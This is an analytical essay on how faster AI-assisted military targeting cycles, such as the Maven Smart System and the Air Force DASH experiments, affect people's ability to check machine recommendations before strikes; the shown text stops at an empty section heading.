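# Time pressure in military AI: how fast decision cycles affect human checking of machine recommendations

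## How a machine's recommendation reaches the person who must approve it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank those targets and propose weapons for striking them. In many of these uses, a person approves or rejects the software's proposal before any weapon is fired. Military leaders want the software largely because it is fast, but they also promise that people will keep making the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a March 2026 post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he wrote that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, while AI can turn work that takes hours or even days into seconds.

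Critics doubt that decisions can be both fast and properly checked by a person. Someone who has only seconds to review a recommendation may approve it without being able to judge it. Whether this happens depends partly on the software and partly on the procedure for using it, which together determine who sees the recommendation, in what form, and at which points someone can still refuse it.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

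A *decision support system* is software that analyses data and offers a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. The recommendation may be a proposed target, the identification of an object, a ranking, a plan or a written assessment. Such systems are older than modern AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and air defence tools that help operators detect objects in the sky. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and armed forces use them for harder questions, such as whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy.

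An autonomous weapon needs no such approval, because once someone activates it, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the international debate has long concentrated on these weapons and neglected other military uses of AI that may matter more. They also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role in the decision, when in many instances the software appears to weaken that role.

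Military writers distinguish between a human *in the loop*, who must approve an action before it happens, and a human *on the loop*, who watches a system that acts unless someone stops it. If the person does nothing, an attack goes ahead only in the second case. Patriot and Aegis, two American air defence systems from the 1980s, have a mode in which they can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Operators who switch on this mode and then supervise the system are on the loop. Neither term implies that the person examines anything, so an officer who approves every proposal without reading it is still formally in the loop.

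### The targeting cycle

The *targeting cycle*, which soldiers also call the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farm building, and the truck may be carrying a rocket launcher.

The video reaches a headquarters together with satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications, which is more than people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. AI is first used at this stage, when computer-vision software, which recognises kinds of object in images, marks the truck and attaches a label such as "rocket launcher". An analyst can look at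 the picture and dismiss a wrong label, but is less able to correct for a launcher the software has missed, because it carries no mark and someone has to find it unaided.

Software can then combine the detection with other information, such as radio signals from the same place, and put the truck on a prioritized list of possible targets. Targeting staff can remove the truck from the list or ask for more evidence before they nominate it.

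Intelligence analysts then consider whether the truck is labelled correctly and who else is near it, and lawyers consider whether the law allows the strike. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British doctrine adds a policy adviser, who considers whether the force should strike even if international law permits it. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or alienate a local community that the force relies on for intelligence. The legal or policy adviser can recommend against the attack, and the commander can refuse it.

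If the commander approves, someone must match the truck with a weapon and with an aircraft or artillery battery that can deliver it. AI can help here too by ranking the options, and in practice the commander may see the weapon and the target together. The steps after approval can be automatic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a US Army version in which software sends the target's details and the order to fire to the artillery unit, but only after a person approves. Sensors then record the effect of the strike, and the assessment is used in choosing the next targets.

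How long all this takes depends on whether planners saw the target coming. *Deliberate targeting* deals with targets that staff can prepare in advance. *Dynamic targeting* deals with those that turn up unexpectedly, and air forces hold back only a small number of aircraft for them. For deliberate air strikes American doctrine sets out a 72-hour cycle, with timelines that date from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco lay out its stages, some of which overlap:

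| Stage | Hours before the day of strikes begins | What the staff produces |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive for air operations |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | One list of targets in order of priority |
| Choice of weapons and allocation of aircraft | 48 to 18 | A plan that matches targets, weapons and aircraft |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | The order for all flights in a 24-hour period |
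| Execution | 0 | The flights themselves |
| Assessment | During and after the strikes | Reports that feed the next list of targets |

Much of those 72 hours goes to clerical and scheduling work. Staffs have compiled the target list largely in spreadsheets and slides, which are slow to make and hard to keep consistent between headquarters. Planners must also find tanker aircraft, crews, radio frequencies and escorts for each mission. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to take over much of this work, but they hold that it cannot replace the planners' judgement about the mission. The cycle could therefore get shorter without reducing the time people spend examining each target, though that time may shrink too.

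A less visible change is that people may check the machine's work at fewer points. The International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned a study of these systems from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, and its observations on the study in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* draw attention to software that merges several analyses into one output. Where a person once took part in identifying a truck, ranking it and choosing the weapon, the system may now present all three as a single proposal to approve or reject. The person then has to decide whether to trust the system, and that decision becomes more complicated as the system takes on more steps.

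### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, replaced it and built the current platform, which the government owns (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

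Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other feeds into one map-based display. At Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS the number has since risen significantly. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a live feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects the object, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

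Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to an official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A Pentagon memo of March 2026 directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. By then every American regional command had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

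Palantir later added language models through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, or build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief at the US agency for satellite intelligence said that such models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. Public information about these functions comes mainly from company material, demonstrations and interviews, so it is hard to tell how much of an actual targeting decision relies on them.

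Anthropic's model Claude was the first to do this work in Maven. The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over the company's limits on military use, and officials planned to move all classified AI work to other models by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that month that the change was complete. He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as openly downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people who build applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar, who speaks for the vendor, reported no operational impact. But different models make different mistakes, so an analyst who has learned to spot one model's errors may have to start again with the next.

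Sankar also denies that AI picks the targets, and describes targeting as a process rather than a choice by the software. The person at the end of that process could still have a very narrow role. After talking with Palantir's representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan wrote in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform could run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

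### Why a plausible recommendation can be wrong

A program that calculates an aircraft's range follows rules that people wrote and gives the same answer whenever it receives the same figures. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can trace the fault. Machine-learning systems instead work with probabilities. They learn from labelled examples what a missile or a tank tends to look like and report how closely a new object matches.

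The ICRC gives an invented example in which a system predicts with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank, then recommends striking it with long-range artillery. If that figure is accurate, about 15 of every 100 vehicles that receive this score are something else, and the screen may not show which ones. The figure may also be too high. It is reliable only while the vehicles in front of the sensor resemble those in the training data, and an enemy has good reason to use disguise, movement and imitation to make them differ. The score also covers only what the object is, not whether civilians are sheltering nearby or whether an attack would be lawful.

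The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems tend to fail in ways that nobody can anticipate in testing, and that one fault can pass into every later function. If the software mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, the ranking will give the lorry a high priority, and the next program will recommend a weapon suited to launchers. Each later step makes sense if the label is right, so the finished proposal looks coherent even though the label is wrong. A language model that summarises the case may make the error harder to notice, because its prose can be just as fluent when the facts are false.

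An approval guards against such errors only if it involves *checking*, which means comparing the recommendation with evidence in a way that could lead the person to reject it. Rereading the summary of the lorry's case would not count, because the summary repeats the error. Watching the original video or reading a report from another source might count.

### The claim in four premises

Informed observers disagree about whether checking survives at high speed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, and infers this from the tools that let users direct the system and validate its labels. Those tools show that people have the means to check. They do not show how often or how well people use them. Summers takes the contrary view that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and argues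 that they should redesign it. The argument that speed undermines judgement rests on four premises:

1. Speed brings military advantage.
2. AI shortens the time people have to decide.
3. Checking takes time that cannot be shortened at will.
4. Hurried people rely more on the machine and miss more of its errors.

These premises are independent of one another. The premise about advantage explains why armed forces do not simply slow down, and it determines what they would give up if they did, but it is not needed to show that haste harms judgement. If it is false, armed forces would be risking worse judgement for no advantage.

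AI may also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before these tools his people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and 97 per cent on gathering the data. If his estimate from memory is even roughly right, software that collects the data could free many hours for judgement. But commanders may prefer to use those hours for more targets, or to cut staff. CSIS quotes a comparison in which an Army corps using Maven in exercises, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is between exercises and a war, and it covers output without showing whether the smaller group caught as many mistakes.

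Checking might not take long if better displays let an analyst find the decisive evidence in seconds. But a display can't speed up the arrival of some evidence. An observer who wants to know whether civilians live in a building, for example, may have to wait until somebody comes out. Time pressure may well increase automation bias, which is psychologists' term for relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants instead of searching for evidence oneself. Time pressure may also make people fall back on their own experience instead. Or the software may be accurate enough that people who rely on it make fewer mistakes than those who deliberate.

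## Why armed forces want faster decisions

At least four separate arguments support the military advantage of speed, which officials often treat as obvious. First, a force that decides quickly can act before its enemy has adjusted. Second, some situations leave little time to act, as when a target is about to move away or a missile is incoming. Third, software lets a small staff handle many more targets. Fourth, a force that keeps slow procedures may lose to a rival that drops them. Each argument justifies haste only in some situations, and each has its own weakness.

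### The official case

In its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), the US Department of Defense promised to equip people to "make better decisions faster". It called this goal *decision advantage* and defined it by five outcomes. One is "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains". The other four concern understanding the battlefield, planning, supply and administration, so speed was only part of the aim. According to Inside Defense, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said when releasing the strategy that decision advantage was the main reason for bringing AI into operations.

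By January 2026 the department had become the Department of War, and its tone had changed. In its AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He told his staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", a term for AI whose behaviour departs from what people intend. Most of the memorandum concerns how fast the department acquires AI, rather than combat. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive internal rules that delay them. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that speed defines victory, and he was also talking about keeping up with industry.

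Parts of the memorandum apply to combat. The Agent Network project will develop AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The managers of this project and six others must report every month on how fast they deploy their tools and on operational cycle times. This gives them a reason to shorten those times, whether or not anyone measures how well people check the results.

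In his 11 March 2026 statement about combat, Admiral Cooper said that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He did not name a system or give an example of Iran reacting too late.

Other armed forces are adopting similar software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic tools. NATO's operational command uses Maven, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. These forces evidently expect some benefit, but that benefit could just as easily be better information or lower staffing as speed.

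### Acting before the enemy has adjusted

Cooper's remark about reactions repeats an idea that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Boyd described combat as a contest between two *decision cycles*. Each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. It then observes the result and starts again. Soldiers call this the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). A force's *tempo* is the rate at which it completes these cycles.

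Suppose an attacking brigade can change its line of advance every four hours, while the defender needs six hours to notice a change, understand it and move reserves. The reserves will keep arriving after the attack has moved elsewhere. Boyd expected such delays to accumulate. The slower side's understanding of the battle would become increasingly outdated, its orders would make less sense to the units receiving them, and eventually it would stop functioning as one force.

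Faster decisions help only if the enemy is reacting to what the faster side does and the faster side understands the situation well enough to choose useful actions. Boyd put most weight on understanding. In his later diagrams, orientation shapes the other three steps. People's experience, training and earlier beliefs influence what they notice and which options occur to them. If they misread the situation, a faster loop repeats the mistake sooner. A headquarters that mistakes a convoy of farm lorries for rocket launchers gains nothing by striking in ten minutes instead of an hour, and it loses 50 minutes in which somebody might have noticed the error.

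AI recommendations enter the loop mainly at the orientation step, because labelling an object and ranking it as a target are ways of interpreting an observation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it as a presumption that AI will both speed up and improve Boyd's loop. Speed and accuracy may rise together if the software improves orientation, for example by showing a radar return next to a video of the same place. But if it only produces labels faster, the force depends on how good those labels are.

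A decision loop also includes observing the result, which limits how much speed is useful. If it takes a day to find out whether a strike destroyed a bridge, a staff that plans three rounds of strikes a day plans each round without knowing what the previous one did. In an article on decision advantage in the contest over beliefs and behaviour, INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that advantage comes from matching the pace of decisions to the environment in which they take effect, which implies that a commander can act too early as well as too late. Public opinion, for instance, may take weeks to shift however quickly a headquarters acts.

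### Targets and missiles that do not wait

Some decisions lose all their value after a fixed moment. If a missile will land in five minutes, even a perfect decision is useless after that. *Deadline pressure* is the shortage of time that such a moment creates. It is the strongest argument for speed, because the defender did not choose the deadline and cannot postpone it.

Commanders make the same argument about targets that move or hide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air commander set up a procedure for "time-sensitive" targets, which he limited to enemy leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. According to *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical record that the U.S. Air Force's air command compiled as the fighting ended, coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against such targets in 30 days. They flew another 686 against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile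 or otherwise important but fell outside the three categories.

Faster decisions speed up an attack substantially only if deciding accounts for much of the delay. In 2003 the air command attacked its dynamic targets by diverting aircraft that were already flying. If the nearest aircraft were instead 40 minutes away and approval took ten minutes, cutting approval to one minute would shorten the total delay from 50 minutes to 41. Keeping an aircraft overhead would save far more time. Part of the approval process can also take place during the flight, as long as someone can still call the aircraft back.

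Attacking a mobile launcher is also only partly comparable to missile defence, because a launcher that drives away may be found again the next day, while a missile must be intercepted before it lands. Commanders therefore have to weigh the harm the launcher could do while they wait against the harm of hitting the wrong vehicle. A headquarters building or an arms factory will usually still be there next week, so this argument does not justify hurrying an attack on it.

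The 2003 figures also illustrate Boyd's point about orientation. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions, 102 were against targets categorized as weapons of mass destruction. American-led inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons when the war began. Some of those missions may still have hit real missiles or launchers, because the air command planned attacks on the weapons and their means of delivery together. But most missions under the fastest procedure were in a category based largely on a false belief, which speed could not correct.

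### Twenty people against two thousand

The argument from scale is that software that sorts possible targets lets the same staff deal with more of them in a day. Without it, a force with thousands of possible targets and few analysts may leave most of them unexamined. The number of decisions matters more here than the speed of any single one. Reviewers then face *volume pressure*, a shortage of time that arises because few people must check many recommendations.

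Advocates usually support the argument by comparing about 20 people using Maven with more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The 20 people worked in a targeting cell of the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The more than 2,000 staff supported the cell for time-critical targets in 2003. Probasco wrote that the exercise cell matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

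Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of them had built or used the system and had reason to think well of it. The paper is mainly about how the Army and its contractors developed the software. The passage comparing the cells does not define performance, which could mean targets per hour, time per target or accuracy, and it gives no source for the 2003 staffing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later described the finding as joint work by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but cited the same 2024 paper. They date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

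The larger number may come from the coalition's air operations centre, which, according to the Air Force's record, had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. None of the later publications says that this is the "two thousand", but the numbers are close. If it is, the comparison is between a small artillery cell and the headquarters of an entire air war. That headquarters planned more than 41,000 flights in a month, including tankers and transport aircraft, and managed the airspace for all of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call planning air strikes significantly more complex than the Army's targeting of artillery and missiles. The saving in labour may still be large, but these figures cannot establish a hundredfold gain.

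The claim has become simpler and stronger as people have repeated it. Fortune (2026) describes artillery targeting with 2,000 fewer service members. Chad Wahlquist of Palantir, whom Sandboxx News calls Maven's chief architect, spoke of 2,000 "intelligence officers" being reduced to 20, in an account that no longer mentioned the exercises.

The evidence is better for narrower tasks, although much of it also comes from the users. Fortune reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress his troops used AI during the Iran war to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. According to The Decoder, a Navy program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

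Army leaders hope to go further, using Maven so that firing units can make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, Probasco writes. That figure includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. The 842 time-sensitive and dynamic missions of 2003 averaged slightly more than one an hour. The gap is very large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the 2003 count leaves out targets that staff considered but never attacked.

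The best objection to the argument from scale is that a force that cuts its staff from 2,000 to 20 cannot easily rebuild it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that impressive software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time complex judgements need. A force that has cut those people is less able to cope when the software fails, and has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

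### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tried to measure what AI adds to planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and held three of them in Las Vegas in 2025. In the first, a two-week experiment in April, military operators and software developers built prototypes together, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The next two experiments compared software with people.

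| Experiment | Task | Speed of the software | Number of options | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Choosing a weapon system for a target | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | Similar to people's |
| DASH 3 | Drafting courses of action for a battle | Under one minute, against about 19 minutes for people | More than people produced | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

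The Air Force designed the tests, judged the answers and announced the findings itself. Henley (2025), who writes for the Air Force wing that took part, reported the speed and the number of options in DASH 2. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* adds that two vendors' tools delivered over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy comparable to people's. That is about 300 solutions for each problem, more than any commander could compare in the time the software saved, so another program would have to discard most of them first. According to the Department of War, 70 per cent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that share to more than 90 per cent. The higher figure is a projection.

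The task in DASH 3, held in September 2025, was harder. Teams from six companies and one from the Air Force built tools that planned whole sequences of action, such as how a bomber might approach a target and which tankers and jamming aircraft it would need. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. In it, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says his team saw no hallucinations, meaning confident but false output from the software. An Air Force lieutenant who took part described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

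In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained why the gap between 97 and 48 per cent was so wide. The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace, using unclassified stand-ins for familiar networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could read.

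The published 97 per cent is for that one tool, so it is weak evidence of what a typical product would achieve. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. People also simulated the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include it. DASH 3 is good evidence that software with well-prepared data can draft plans faster and with fewer errors than hurried people doing an unfamiliar task. A comparison with experienced planners working on familiar problems would be more informative, since the software would assist such planners in a real headquarters. Neither experiment included an enemy who was trying to mislead the software.

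### Keeping up with a rival

The competitive argument for faster decisions is usually that an army that waits for a person to approve each strike will lose to a rival that has removed this step. Task & Purpose, a military news site, states that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing people. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy said only that competitors have announced plans to field AI for military advantage, which they could do while still requiring a person's approval. The argument needs evidence that a rival has removed that approval and fights better as a result.

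How much a rival would gain by removing human approval depends on how long the rest of its targeting cycle takes. If approval takes ten minutes of a 72-hour cycle, removing it shortens the cycle by about 0.2 per cent, too little for an enemy to notice. If software has cut everything else to 20 minutes, the same ten minutes are a third of the total, and an impatient commander will see the person as the obstacle. The pressure to remove a human check therefore grows as the rest of the process gets faster, even if the check takes no longer than before.

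Removing the person also has a military drawback. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that an opponent can exploit reliance on autonomous systems by corrupting their data or feeding them deceptive inputs. A person who refuses a recommendation that seems odd is one defence against this. But that person has to be able to recognise the deception, which may take the time that removing them was meant to save.

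A more basic objection is that speed gives neither side an advantage over the other once both have it. Suppose two countries each take an hour to decide how to answer a reported attack. If one cuts this to ten minutes, it gains 50 minutes on the other. If the other follows, the gain disappears, and each government has only ten minutes to find out whether the report is false. Both would be safer if both had stayed slow, but each may still prefer to speed up because it fears being the slower one more than it values the extra time. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if speeding up is the better choice for each side whatever the other does.

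The lost time matters most in a crisis that could still end without war. When American officials learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first leaned towards air strikes. They deliberated in secret for almost a week and chose a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leadership time to back down. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had needed to act in the first 24 hours.

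The objection is weaker once armies are already fighting. When two artillery batteries are firing at each other, there is no peace left to preserve, and the slower one may not survive. The objection also doesn't settle what a single government should do, since staying slow alone does not make its rival wait. Governments can agree on limits, though each would need a way to verify that the other was complying. They can also make delay less dangerous. Nuclear-armed states put missiles on submarines partly so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all, and a government whose forces can survive a first strike has less reason to respond to a warning within minutes. Dispersing aircraft or moving a headquarters can do the same for conventional forces.

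### What sets the pace of a campaign

The timetable of an air campaign can keep a faster decision from producing a faster or better result, which all four arguments assume it will. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before the day of strikes. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from other missions, which also changes their tankers and escorts, and staff can rarely work through all the consequences in time. Allocating the aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who believe AI could reduce this to a few hours. Until that happens, software that finds a target in seconds may only add to the targets waiting for the next day's plan.

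Ammunition is another limit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that artillery units which fire faster with Maven's help will soon run out unless resupply speeds up too. Resupply planners need to know, for example, how many shells each unit has left and which trucks can reach it, but small units often keep this information in separate spreadsheets. Weather can also stop a campaign. In 2003 it cancelled or spoiled 1,502 flights, and about two-thirds of the weather cancellations fell within three days.

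The pace of the strikes on Iran is a poor measure of what faster decisions achieved. CSIS says Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Yet without Maven, coalition aircraft in 2003 struck 19,898 aim points in 30 days, or about 660 a day. Most of these aim points were in areas where crews looked for targets themselves or where ground troops had asked for support, and excluding them leaves about 140 a day. Neither figure refutes CSIS, because one target can contain several aim points and a daily average is different from an opening day, but they show how much the tenfold figure depends on what one counts.

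After three weeks the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). Planners may have been running short of worthwhile targets or saving munitions, since the software had presumably not become slower. The public figures do not separate these two causes.

Faster decisions are most likely to change an outcome when a weapon is ready and the opportunity will pass before a slower staff can act. Missile defence and artillery duels often meet these conditions. They are less common in a long bombing campaign against fixed targets, where a day's delay may make little difference. When such a campaign ends is also a political choice. DefenseScoop reports that in March 2026 President Trump said the operation in Iran might end soon because there was "practically nothing left to target", while officials had spoken of several weeks or longer.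 The Air Force's record of the 2003 Iraq war lists a stable Iraq as the first political objective. American forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but years of insurgency followed.

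## What checking a recommendation consists of

A force can cut hours of scheduling from its targeting cycle without making any strike less accurate, but cutting the time spent on checking may let more errors through. Checking a recommendation means comparing it with evidence in a way that could lead the person to reject it. The evidence must be able to contradict the recommendation, and the person must be willing and allowed to act on a contradiction. A review does not count as checking if the reviewer would have had no chance of noticing an error if there had been one.

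### Approving, monitoring and understanding the model

Approving a strike is an act of authority, and a commander can do it without checking the recommendation against any evidence. An analyst who compares the software's label with the video has checked the label, even if she has no power to stop the attack. A log of approvals therefore records who took responsibility and when, but not whether anyone looked at the evidence.

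Monitoring means watching whether a system works as expected. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Under the Navy's flight manual, they should stay out of the loop but watch the launch closely. Kahn argues from such cases that having a person oversee a machine is not a safeguard in itself, and that intervening can cause accidents. But catapult launches are much alike and a bad one is obvious within seconds, whereas a wrong target label may never be discovered because the strike can destroy the evidence. An operator can monitor a targeting system, for example by confirming that every video feed is working, and still not know whether the truck on the screen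 is a rocket launcher.

A person can know how a model reached its answer without knowing whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose software reports whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the report. If the software draws the route, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. Most explanations that researchers have tested show only which features influenced the answer. A military equivalent would be a coloured patch over the part of a truck that contributed most to the label "rocket launcher". A farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes could produce the same patch, so the patch would not show whether the label was right.

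Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the recommendation, people working with the software did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score had the same effect without any explanation. The pattern fits the theory well, but five cases are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, with access to the published results.

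### Five questions about one truck

Suppose software has labelled a truck beside a farm building as a rocket launcher and proposes an air strike. The people who review the proposal must answer five questions between them, and more computing can speed up part of the work on each.

| Question | Evidence that could change the answer | What computing can speed up | What needs a person's attention or a new observation |
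|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a rocket launcher? | The original video, images from another angle, radar or radio signals | Finding the images and lining them up | Looking at them, or sending a drone back if they are unclear |
| Is the source recent and independent? | The time and origin of each report | Sorting reports by time and tracing them to their origin | Judging whether two reports share an origin, or observing again if the newest is too old |
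| What else would explain the data? | Details that fit a lorry, a decoy or a wreck better | Finding similar past cases and listing other possible labels | Thinking of explanations outside the software's categories |
| Who else is there? | A long watch on the building, reports from people who know the area | Counting people in stored video | Waiting to see who comes out |
| Is the strike lawful and worth it? | Expected civilian harm, military value, wider consequences | Estimating the damage from each weapon | The judgement of the commander and advisers |

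A clear picture may be enough to identify the object in seconds. The picture also has to be recent, since the launcher may have left and a lorry parked in its place. Software can read the time stamp instantly, but if the image is six hours old, the checker needs a new one.

A second report is much more useful if it is independent of the first. Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers and 850 really are, in line with the 85 per cent confidence score in the ICRC's invented example. An observer on the ground, whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's, confirms nine in ten of the real launchers and wrongly confirms one in ten of the other vehicles. Of the 780 vehicles the observer confirms, 15 are not launchers, so the error rate falls from 15 per cent to about 2 per cent. The observer also fails to confirm 85 real launchers. If the second report comes from someone who just passed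 on the software's label, it confirms all 1,000 vehicles, including the 150 that are not launchers. The ICRC wants users to be able to compare an output with another source, and considers one system's output alone unlikely to be a sufficient basis for deciding that an object is a lawful target.

Other explanations are harder to find because the reviewer first has to think of them. Software can list its second and third choices, but only from the categories it has learned. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which surveillance software lost track of a role-player who left a hotel by a side exit, lightly disguised and with head lowered. The software moved that camera's feed down its list, below better matches. An analyst had no obvious reason to review the footage until another sensor suggested that the person had left the building. The analyst then rewound it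 and recognised the person by an uneven walk. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, took part in the exercise and presents it as an illustration rather than proof.

Whether civilians are present is often the slowest question to answer, because the reviewer is trying to establish an absence. Fok and Weld point out a similar imbalance in the maze, where a valid route proves that there is a solution but a faulty route doesn't prove that there is none. One frame of a child at the farmhouse door settles that civilians are there, but a hundred frames of a closed door only make it more likely that the house is empty, so someone has to decide how much observation is enough. The ICRC notes that "tactical patience", which means allowing more time before an attack, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and cites US Army guidance from 2016.

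The last question is partly one of values. Software can estimate how many people are within each weapon's blast radius, but the law also requires a judgement on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC holds that only people can make this judgement. A staff that has discussed in advance when it would strike a launcher near a farmhouse will need less time when one appears, provided that the real case resembles the one it discussed.

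Several people can work on these questions at once, so the whole check may take little longer than the slowest question. Adding analysts then stops helping, because they would still have to wait for people to leave the farmhouse. The answers also go out of date at different rates. When the commander approves the strike, the identification may still be valid, but the report that the house was empty may not be. Someone has to check again that the house is empty just before the attack.

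### Verification complexity

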